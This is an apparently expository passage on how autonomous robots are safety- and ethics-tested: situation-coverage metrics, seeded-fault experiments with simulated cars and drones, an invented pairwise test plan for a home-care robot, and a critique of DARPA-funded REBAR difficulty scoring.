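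This robot could have had a perfect score on three common measures of testing. *Code coverage* is the share of the program that the tests have run. If the program distinguishes dry, wet and icy roads, tests in those conditions run all of that code, and there is no code for snow to leave untested. *Requirements coverage* compares the robot with a list of things it must do, and designers who forgot about snow will not have written a requirement for it. *Scenario coverage* uses scripted sequences of events. These scripts tend to be few and to follow a planned course, but the courier got into trouble after leaving its planned course.

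A list of situations includes snow only if somebody writes "snow" under "ground". Alexander and colleagues think testers are more likely to do so if they start by asking what kinds of ground and weather exist. Because this way of writing tests is so indirect, the testers probably won't repeat the programmers' wrong assumptions, though they may make others. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, gives the size of the space in which robots operate as one reason testers struggle to anticipate failures.

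### Elements, interactions and combinations

Before a test starts, testers can check large-scale elements, such as whether there is a car, a child or a tree on the map and whether it is raining. Small-scale interactions appear only during the run, when the robot follows another vehicle, overtakes it or meets it head-on. Large-scale elements are easier to arrange but provide weaker evidence, because a robot may never go near the lorry on its map. In a care home, the daughter's presence in the room is a large-scale element, while her interrupting the robot as it reminds her father is a small-scale interaction.

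Alexander and colleagues use the example of a driverless car at a junction. The junction can have roads in up to four directions and must have at least one, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible shapes, including dead ends. The car can meet another car, a bicycle, a lorry or a pedestrian. Covering *every element* means including all 15 + 4 = 19 shapes and road users in the tests, and covering *every pair* means including all 15 × 4 = 60 combinations of a shape and a road user.

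Suppose the car's software ignores the length of lorries, so the car turns too early at a T-junction while a lorry is still turning. A tester who sends a lorry to a crossroads and a bicycle to the T-junction covers both the lorry and the T-junction but misses the fault. Filling all 60 boxes requires testing a lorry at a T-junction. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that even this test may miss the fault, because it also depends on directions, speeds and timing.

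Testers can go on to triples and larger *N-way combinations*. With *k* elements that have *v* values each, the number of combinations to cover is

$$\binom{k}{N}v^N.$$

*SASSI* (Lesage and Alexander, 2021) applies this measure to a simulated factory arm that carries parts to a welder beside a human worker. The elements are yes-or-no conditions taken from a safety analysis. Lesage and Alexander tried six search methods with 1,000 runs each, and every method covered about 55% of the pairs. Some of the missing pairs are impossible, since the worker cannot be at the bench and the welder at once. Coverage of single conditions was 75%, which implies that half the conditions appeared in only one of their two states. That alone limits pair coverage to about 56%, so the runs covered nearly all the pairs that those states allowed.

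### The uniformity hypothesis

Each box stands for many situations. A tester who ticks "lorry at a T-junction" after one run assumes that the car would behave the same way, or at least fail the same way, with any other lorry at any other T-junction. Alexander and colleagues call this assumption the *uniformity hypothesis*. They write that a coverage metric "without a theory behind it is of little value", meaning that testers need a reason to believe they have divided the situations into the right boxes. Otherwise coverage is too easy to obtain. For example, a tester could sort all situations by day of the week and reach 100% coverage with seven tests, one for each day.

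They suggest three sources for such a theory: past problems with similar systems, a general model of how such robots work, and a step-by-step breakdown of the environment from broad categories to specific ones. For care robots, the first source could be records of complaints and incidents in care homes.

Testers can also check the hypothesis by running several situations from the same box. If the robot passes some and fails others, the box is too coarse. The pill-sorting robot would fail this check even if testers repeated the same situation, because it picks its action at random.

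### Experiments with seeded faults

Researchers test whether coverage helps by planting known faults in a robot's software (*seeding*) and counting how many each testing method reveals. Hawkins and Alexander (2019) did this in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, using a car that had to find a target on a road map without hitting anything or leaving its lane. They sorted maps by three distances (from start to target, from target to nearest obstacle, and from target to previous junction). They divided each distance into six levels, giving 6³ = 216 cells.

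The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 maps and ran only those that fell into an empty cell. The random method was given the same computing time and ran every map it generated. Both methods ran each map once with each of seven seeded faults, such as halving the distance at which the car looked for road markings. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

| | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
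| Cells filled, out of 216 | About 170 (80%) | About 78 (36%) |
| Seeded faults found, out of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | About 27% | About 20% |

The guided method covered more than twice as many cells but found the same faults. In further runs, differences in coverage accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault.

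The faults were too easy to trigger for the main result to come out any other way. Hawkins and Alexander had seeded 20 faults but used only the seven easiest to trigger, because the car was so unreliable that about a third of runs included an accident even with no seeded fault. One random map in five revealed all seven faults, so 20 random maps would have had a 99% chance of including at least one that did, and the random method ran 218 maps.

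Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, moved to CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. Their car met one other vehicle at a T-junction in 12 ways, under eight weather and road conditions with six levels each. They compared random testing with a coverage-guided generator that favoured the values it had used least. With no seeded fault, the car failed in 30 of 100 runs under each method. Three faults seeded in the software that detects other vehicles added 39, 24 and 10 failures under random testing, and 28, 21 and 7 under coverage-guided testing.

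Tahir and Alexander still preferred the guided method because it tried the 12 encounters about equally often. Random testing spread its runs so unevenly that some encounters showed a failure rate of 100%. Even coverage helps show where a robot is weak, but the advantage is modest here because 100 runs give each encounter only about eight, which leaves each failure rate uncertain by some 30 percentage points either way.

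Proma and Alexander suspected that these faults were too crude, so they repeated the study with subtler ones in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (2023). The normal car reacts to another vehicle when its software detects one with at least 70% confidence. The 2021 fault raised this threshold to 95%, and the 2023 fault to 80%. The guided method had no advantage over random testing, although Proma and Alexander had expected one. With one fault seeded, the guided method recorded 27 failures, fewer than with no fault, so background failures were evidently hiding the fault's effect.

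In the factory study, searches guided by signs of danger rather than coverage also did no better than random search. The simulation still exposed hazards that the safety analysis had missed, such as a worker colliding with a stationary arm.

In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) of the York group flew a simulated drone through a mine. They described its surroundings with five two-valued elements: a corner, an obstacle, a waypoint near a wall, darkness and a person. These give 2⁵ = 32 possible situations. The drone had to avoid collisions and slow down near people. All three faults deliberately introduced into the tests led to violations, which the monitoring software detected. For example, the drone failed to slow down when its detection of a person was delayed by three seconds. It also hit a bar in total darkness.

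This is evidence that the monitoring works, but not that coverage helps to find faults. SCALOFT draws its situations at random and uses the grid to count them, and the study does not compare it with another method. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) take a similar grid, add the probability of moving from one situation to another, and calculate which situations carry a high risk.

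*EAST* (2026), a newer study from outside this series, compares systematic and random ways of generating safety tests for AI-controlled robots, and its results are similar to those of the car studies. The systematic method's rate of valid tests was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of unrestricted random generation. It had no clear advantage in triggering safety violations over random generation restricted to legal tests.

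### What the comparisons leave open

These experiments are evidence against the claim that spreading tests evenly over a convenient grid finds more faults than random testing with the same effort, at least in simple simulated vehicles. They do not address the snow problem, because both methods in each car study drew on the same list of elements. If that list had lacked snow, neither method would have produced a situation with snow. The studies also did not test whether writing such a list leads testers to situations that designers forgot.

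The seeded faults also suited random testing, because a car with poor vision has problems in almost every situation. If a fault had instead appeared in only one of the 216 cells, and any map in that cell revealed it, the guided method would have had an 80% chance of finding it on average, compared with 36% for the random method. Ethical faults may well be of this rarer kind, since they often depend on a particular combination of person, request and risk.

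Supporters can also point out that the 2019 grid had no theoretical basis, and that Hawkins and Alexander chose its three distances mostly because they were easy to implement. But supporters could excuse any bad result by blaming the grid. In a fairer test, researchers would specify the grid and the type of fault in advance. Proma and Alexander predicted that coverage would do better on subtler faults, but their prediction failed.

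### A test plan for a home-care robot

The following plan is an invented illustration, and nobody has run it. A robot notices that a resident has missed a dose of medicine, and five elements of the situation can vary:

| Element | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is with him | Nobody | Nurse | Daughter |
| His state | Calm | Upset | Drowsy |
| His request | None | "Get help" | "Don't tell my daughter" |
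| Risk from the missed dose | Slight | Moderate | Serious |
| Wishes of others | None known | Daughter wants to know | Doctor wants to know |

Five elements with three values each give 3⁵ = 243 full combinations. The five elements form ten pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so there are 90 value pairs to cover. Each test covers ten of them, so covering them all takes at least nine tests.

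Nine are not quite enough, however. Nine tests would have to cover every value pair exactly once, so each value would appear in three tests. That makes 45 instances of two tests sharing a value. But there are only 36 ways to choose two tests out of nine, so some two tests would share two values and repeat a pair. The smallest complete plan has 11 tests:

| Test | With him | State | Request | Risk | Wishes of others |
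|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | Calm | None | Slight | None known |
| 2 | Nobody | Drowsy | Get help | Moderate | Daughter |
| 3 | Nurse | Calm | Don't tell daughter | Moderate | Daughter |
| 4 | Nurse | Upset | None | Serious | Daughter |
| 5 | Nurse | Upset | Get help | Slight | Doctor |
| 6 | Daughter | Upset | Get help | Moderate | None known |
| 7 | Nobody | Upset | Don't tell daughter | Serious | Doctor |
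| 8 | Daughter | Calm | Get help | Serious | Doctor |
| 9 | Daughter | Drowsy | None | Moderate | Doctor |
| 10 | Daughter | Drowsy | Don't tell daughter | Slight | Daughter |
| 11 | Nurse | Drowsy | Don't tell daughter | Serious | None known |

Suppose the robot follows a simple rule. If the risk is serious, it tells whoever is with the resident, or calls the nurse if he is alone. Otherwise it does what he asks and records the missed dose. Suppose too that ethicists approve of what it does in all 11 tests, so it passes them all with 100% pair coverage. In test 8 it tells the daughter, whose father has asked for help. In test 10 it keeps the resident's secret because the risk is slight. In tests 7 and 11 it informs the nurse, which the resident has not forbidden.

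Suppose the daughter is visiting, her father has asked the robot not to tell her about a missed dose, and missing the dose is dangerous. The robot tells her, although it could have called the nurse and kept his secret. It makes this mistake only when all three conditions hold, which they do in nine of the 243 combinations. The test plan includes none of the nine.

For any three elements, the 11 tests include only 11 of the 27 possible combinations of values. Eleven tests drawn at random would have had a 34% chance of including this conflict. To be sure of finding it, testers would have to cover all 270 value triples, which takes at least 27 tests. They could also add a few tests for conflicts they already suspect, such as when the resident is hiding something from the person best placed to help.

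It is easy to run more tests in a simulator, but each test also needs a verdict. Alexander and colleagues base their pass criteria on broad safety requirements, such as never touching a person above a certain speed. A simulator can check those automatically, but not whether a robot was right to keep a secret. In test 10, the daughter wants to know about missed doses and her drowsy father doesn't want her told. Some ethicists would approve of the robot's silence, while others would give a drowsy man's request less weight. Without an agreed verdict, the test still raises the coverage figure but cannot count as a pass or a failure.

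Ideally, ethicists would settle the verdicts before the robot runs, so that its behaviour doesn't influence their judgement. They could accept more than one action in a test, and testers could report separately any test on which the ethicists disagree. Easy and hard tests would still count equally in the tally of passes.

In an ethical test plan, testers assume that the robot behaves the same way throughout a box and also that the same verdict is right throughout it. The second assumption can fail when the plan omits a relevant fact. For example, the plan records only that the daughter is in the room, but telling her about the dangerous missed dose may be right if she has legal authority over her father's medical care.

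## REBAR: scoring a robot by the difficulty of the ethical tests it passes

Counting passed tests gives a robot as much credit for handling an easy situation as a hard one. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) propose rating the difficulty of each test from 0 to 100 and scoring a robot by the difficulty of the tests it passes. They tried this on a simulated drone that searches an area for military targets and reports them. The drone doesn't reason from cases, but REBAR scores what a robot does regardless of how it decides, so testers could adapt it to a case-based robot.

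DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the work. It runs a programme called ASIMOV, which is separate from Google's benchmark of the same name. The programme's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asked for ways to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how well an autonomous weapon would behave in it. Kitware, a software company with a contract under the programme, names REBAR's last author, Arslan Basharat, as the principal investigator.

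### From principles to a simulated flight

REBAR starts from the US Defense Department's five principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Nobody can measure these directly, so Diller and colleagues break them down into 43 attributes, such as object detection. They break the attributes down into 121 behaviours, such as detecting objects that matter to the task, and the behaviours into 135 *observables*, which a computer can check in the records of a simulation. For example, the drone achieves one observable if it detects a vehicle in at least half the camera frames that show it.

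This works better for some principles than for others. A simulated flight provides little evidence of whether an organisation has taken deliberate steps against unintended bias (the equitable principle) or whether staff understand how a system was developed (the traceable principle).

To create the tests, a user describes a scenario in words, including ranges such as one or two vehicles 20 to 40 metres away. A language model turns the description into settings for a simulator, and other software varies the weather, the quality of the GPS signal or the number of bystanders. During each run, the testers use *test ports* to read what the robot has detected and decided, as well as what it does.

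Testers can also replace the drone's object detection with correct answers from the simulator. If the drone still misbehaves, the fault must be in its reasoning. This separates ethical reasoning from the evidence it relies on, as Dennis and Fisher wanted.

### How light rain holds the difficulty at 20

Each observable has a table that converts the conditions of a test into difficulty ratings. Diller and colleagues give an example for detecting vehicles:

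| Factor | Setting in the example | Difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|
| Time from solar noon | 5 hours | Between 60 and 70 |
| Rain | Level 1 | 20 |
| Fog | Level 2 | 30 |
| Altitude | 3,000 metres | Just over 50 |

The difficulty of the whole test is the lowest of the four ratings, 20. If the rain rises to level 2 and the fog falls to level 1, the difficulty is still 20, but the lowest rating is now the one for fog. Diller and colleagues reason that a pass can certify a robot only up to the difficulty of the easiest condition it faced.

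That is cautious, but it loses a lot of information. With no rain, the rain rating is 10, so a drone that spots a vehicle through the thickest fog from 6,000 metres scores 10, the same as it would at noon in clear air from 500 metres. If each factor takes one of its ten ratings, there are 10,000 combinations, of which 5,904 (59%) have a difficulty of 10 or 20 and only one has a difficulty of 100.

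Treating all tests with the same rating as equivalent is another uniformity hypothesis, and it looks doubtful here. Fog alone can hide a vehicle, even in dry weather. A tester who wants to know where the drone fails should keep the separate ratings as well as the minimum.

### What the drone got wrong

In the experiment, the drone flew to an area named in an intelligence report, searched it in parallel strips, and marked a target once it had met certain conditions. Diller and colleagues ran it in 215 configurations, which gave 12 levels of difficulty. They report results for five of the 43 attributes. The drone did well at detecting objects and at classifying civilians and enemy forces, and it usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in low-difficulty configurations. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should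 deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

The mission success rate alone would not have shown that the drone could recognise civilians but did not take them into account when it marked a target. The cause may be the drone's design. Diller and colleagues list three conditions for engaging a target: a confident detection, several views from different angles and a consistent label across frames. None of these concerns the people nearby. An engineer might have noticed this omission by reading the list, but it would be harder to spot in a more complicated robot.

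The bystander result also has to be considered together with mission success, because a drone that never marked anything would have a perfect record on bystanders. Similarly, a robot that refuses every command passes a test made up only of improper commands.

Diller and colleagues write that they sampled unique combinations from a printed list of settings: four directions of approach, two levels of concealment, three densities of civilians and three distances to them. These settings allow only 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations, fewer than the 215 configurations reported, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. There may have been an unlisted setting with three values, such as the weather, which would allow 216 combinations, and one lost run, but this is a guess. Without the full list of settings, nobody else can calculate the experiment's test coverage.

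### Failing an easy test can raise the score

REBAR reports two numbers for each attribute. The *score* is the lowest difficulty among the items the robot passed, with a small adjustment on some items for how far it beat or missed the threshold. The *confidence* is the share of items the robot passed, so it doesn't measure statistical certainty.

Diller and colleagues illustrate the scoring with an attribute that depends on three observables, rated 30, 50 and 80. The first two rows below are theirs, and the others follow from the same rule.

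| Items the robot passes | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 50 and 80 | 30 | 100% |
| 50 and 80 | 50 | 67% |
| 30 and 50 | 30 | 67% |
| 80 only | 80 | 33% |

A robot that passes every item scores 30. If it fails the easiest item, that item drops out of the calculation and the score rises to 50. Averaged over these two runs, its score is 40 and its confidence is 83%. Diller and colleagues intend this because they want to track successes and failures independently. As a result, either number can mislead if read alone.

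Reading them together isn't always enough either. The middle two rows have the same confidence, but the robot that failed the easier item gets the higher score. A buyer comparing these two robots would probably prefer the wrong one. Counting a failed item as zero would prevent this, but a single failure would then reduce the whole score to zero. Reporting the pass rate at each level of difficulty would be more informative.

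Anyone who reuses the method also needs to decide how to calculate confidence, because the written formula and the printed example disagree. The formula uses only the level immediately below. In the run with one failure, it would give the attribute a confidence of 100%, because both behaviours under the attribute still have a score. The example gives 67% because it counts the observables themselves. Counting observables is safer, since the failure would otherwise not affect confidence at the higher levels.

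### Ethical difficulty or poor visibility?

Rain, fog, altitude and the time of day all affect how hard it is to see a vehicle. In its call, however, DARPA said it wanted to understand how autonomous weapons reason about complex ethical situations, rather than measure how well they detect objects. Diller and colleagues also describe a broader scale of "ethical tensions" from 1 to 5, but their examples are again about visibility. Finding an object in an open field on a clear day is a 1, and finding it among clutter on a rainy day is a 5.

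There is some reason to count bad weather as part of a test's difficulty, since it makes a robot more likely to mistake a civilian car for a military one, and that mistake can kill people. The experiment also varied how many civilians were present and how close they were, which has more to do with ethics. But a choice can be hard even when the robot sees everything clearly. A care robot may see that a resident has refused his heart medicine and still face a difficult decision about whether to tell anyone. In a dark room, it may struggle to notice a dropped vitamin, although deciding what to do about it would be easy.

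The minimum rule might suit moral conflict better than it suits the weather. Suppose ethicists rate the strongest reason for notifying a carer and the strongest reason against, each from 0 to 100. If serious harm rates 90 and a firm refusal rates 80, the difficulty is 80, the lower of the two. If the medicine only relieves a mild itch and the harm rates 10, the difficulty falls to 10. That seems right, because little is at stake and the robot can simply respect the refusal.

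A scale like this would need its own checks, because ethicists may disagree about the difficulty ratings and, for the hardest tests, about the right action.

### Other work in the DARPA programme

DARPA awarded seven ASIMOV contracts. "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," the programme's manager said in an announcement by DARPA (2024).

The call for proposals sets targets for the benchmarks themselves. One is for *coverage*, which here means the share of scenarios that a benchmark can score, not case coverage or test coverage. A benchmark that can score 800 of 1,000 scenarios has 80% coverage. The target was 80% for the first year and 95% for the second. DARPA's example accepts a measurement made "correctly, or without outputting an error". By the second standard, a benchmark that always produced some number would reach 100% coverage, even if some of its numbers were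 wrong. Another target is for *repeatability*, the share of slightly varied scenarios for which a benchmark returns the same levels. Diller and colleagues report neither coverage nor repeatability for REBAR.

*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a team from MIT and the defence company Saab, reports results on choosing which scenarios to test. The paper acknowledges DARPA funding without naming the programme, but Saab lists two of the researchers among the leaders of its ASIMOV team. Their method learns two models as testing proceeds. One predicts measurable outcomes, such as fire damage, from a scenario's settings. The other uses pairwise comparisons to predict which outcomes a stakeholder would prefer. The method then picks scenarios that would be most informative or that rank highly on the stakeholder's criterion.

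Parashar and colleagues tested the method on electricity grids, a firefighting drone and traffic routes. It found up to twice as many of the best-ranked test cases as the methods they compared it with. In the larger grid, with 40 settings, it clearly beat random sampling and a simpler learning method, but in the smaller grid the simpler method also did fairly well. The car studies of situation coverage found no such advantage over random testing, but they spread their tests evenly, while this method concentrates on outcomes that someone has said are important. Concentrating the tests this way should help most when the important scenarios are rare.

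However, no stakeholders took part in the main experiments. GPT-4o made the comparisons by following written instructions, such as to put under-served areas first and cost second. Parashar and colleagues then measured success with a formula they wrote to match those instructions. The results therefore show that the method can find scenarios that fit a stated criterion, but not whether people would apply the criterion that way. The method also needs a complete list of relevant outcomes in advance, so it can't find a moral consideration that its designers left out. According to MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems*, the team still needs a user study to learn whether the scenarios help people make real decisions.

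Two of the researchers behind the pill-sorting robot, Ronald Arkin and Alan Wagner, worked on ASIMOV with the defence company Lockheed Martin. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes assessing the difficulty of a mission and the capability of the weapon before any simulation, then separately scoring the weapon's behaviour in the simulation. The result is a number for legal compliance, where 0 means illegal and 1 means barely legal, and optional letters for ethical conduct beyond what the law requires. In the paper's example, an enemy convoy is between a hospital, an apartment building and a lone taxi. This mission is difficult even in clear weather because of who might be nearby. The paper reports no test results.

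Military Embedded Systems reported that another contractor, CoVar, is building a test system called GEARS with the same simulator that REBAR uses. Searches found no published results from GEARS.

### Using the method on a case-based robot

The test ports are probably the most useful part of REBAR for a case-based robot. Testers could use them to record the features the robot detected, the case it retrieved, how closely that case matched and what the robot then did. Suppose the robot calls a nurse after a resident misses a dose, and the ethicists agree that it should. If the record shows that the robot wrongly detected a fall and followed a case about falls, it passed by accident and may not call a nurse the next time a resident misses a dose.

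Difficulty ratings would also help, provided they include how far each test is from the stored cases. A test that copies a stored case is at distance zero, so the minimum rule would rightly give it a difficulty of zero, however hard the ethicists found it.

Testers would have to add ethicists' verdicts, because no rule as simple as the one against marking targets near bystanders can determine when a care robot should keep a secret. They also need to record the robot's requests for human help separately, because REBAR's observables allow only a pass or a fail. Asking for help may be right in an unfamiliar situation, but it is useless if the robot does it every time.

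REBAR takes a lot of work to set up and maintain. Diller and colleagues write that people need expertise in both robotics and the field of use to build and update the breakdown of principles and the software that reads the simulation records. They hope generative AI can take over part of the job, but tying its output to real situations remains difficult. Whenever designers gave a care robot a new feature, someone would have to add matching observables and difficulty ratings.

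Diller and colleagues also point out that a simulation cannot measure how reliable a physical off switch is or how well the robot resists tampering. Testing a care robot would add the problem of simulating the resident. The bystanders in the drone's tests varied in number and distance, but a simulated resident has to answer the robot, change his mind and perhaps get angry, and his reactions would be only as realistic as the designers' guesses.
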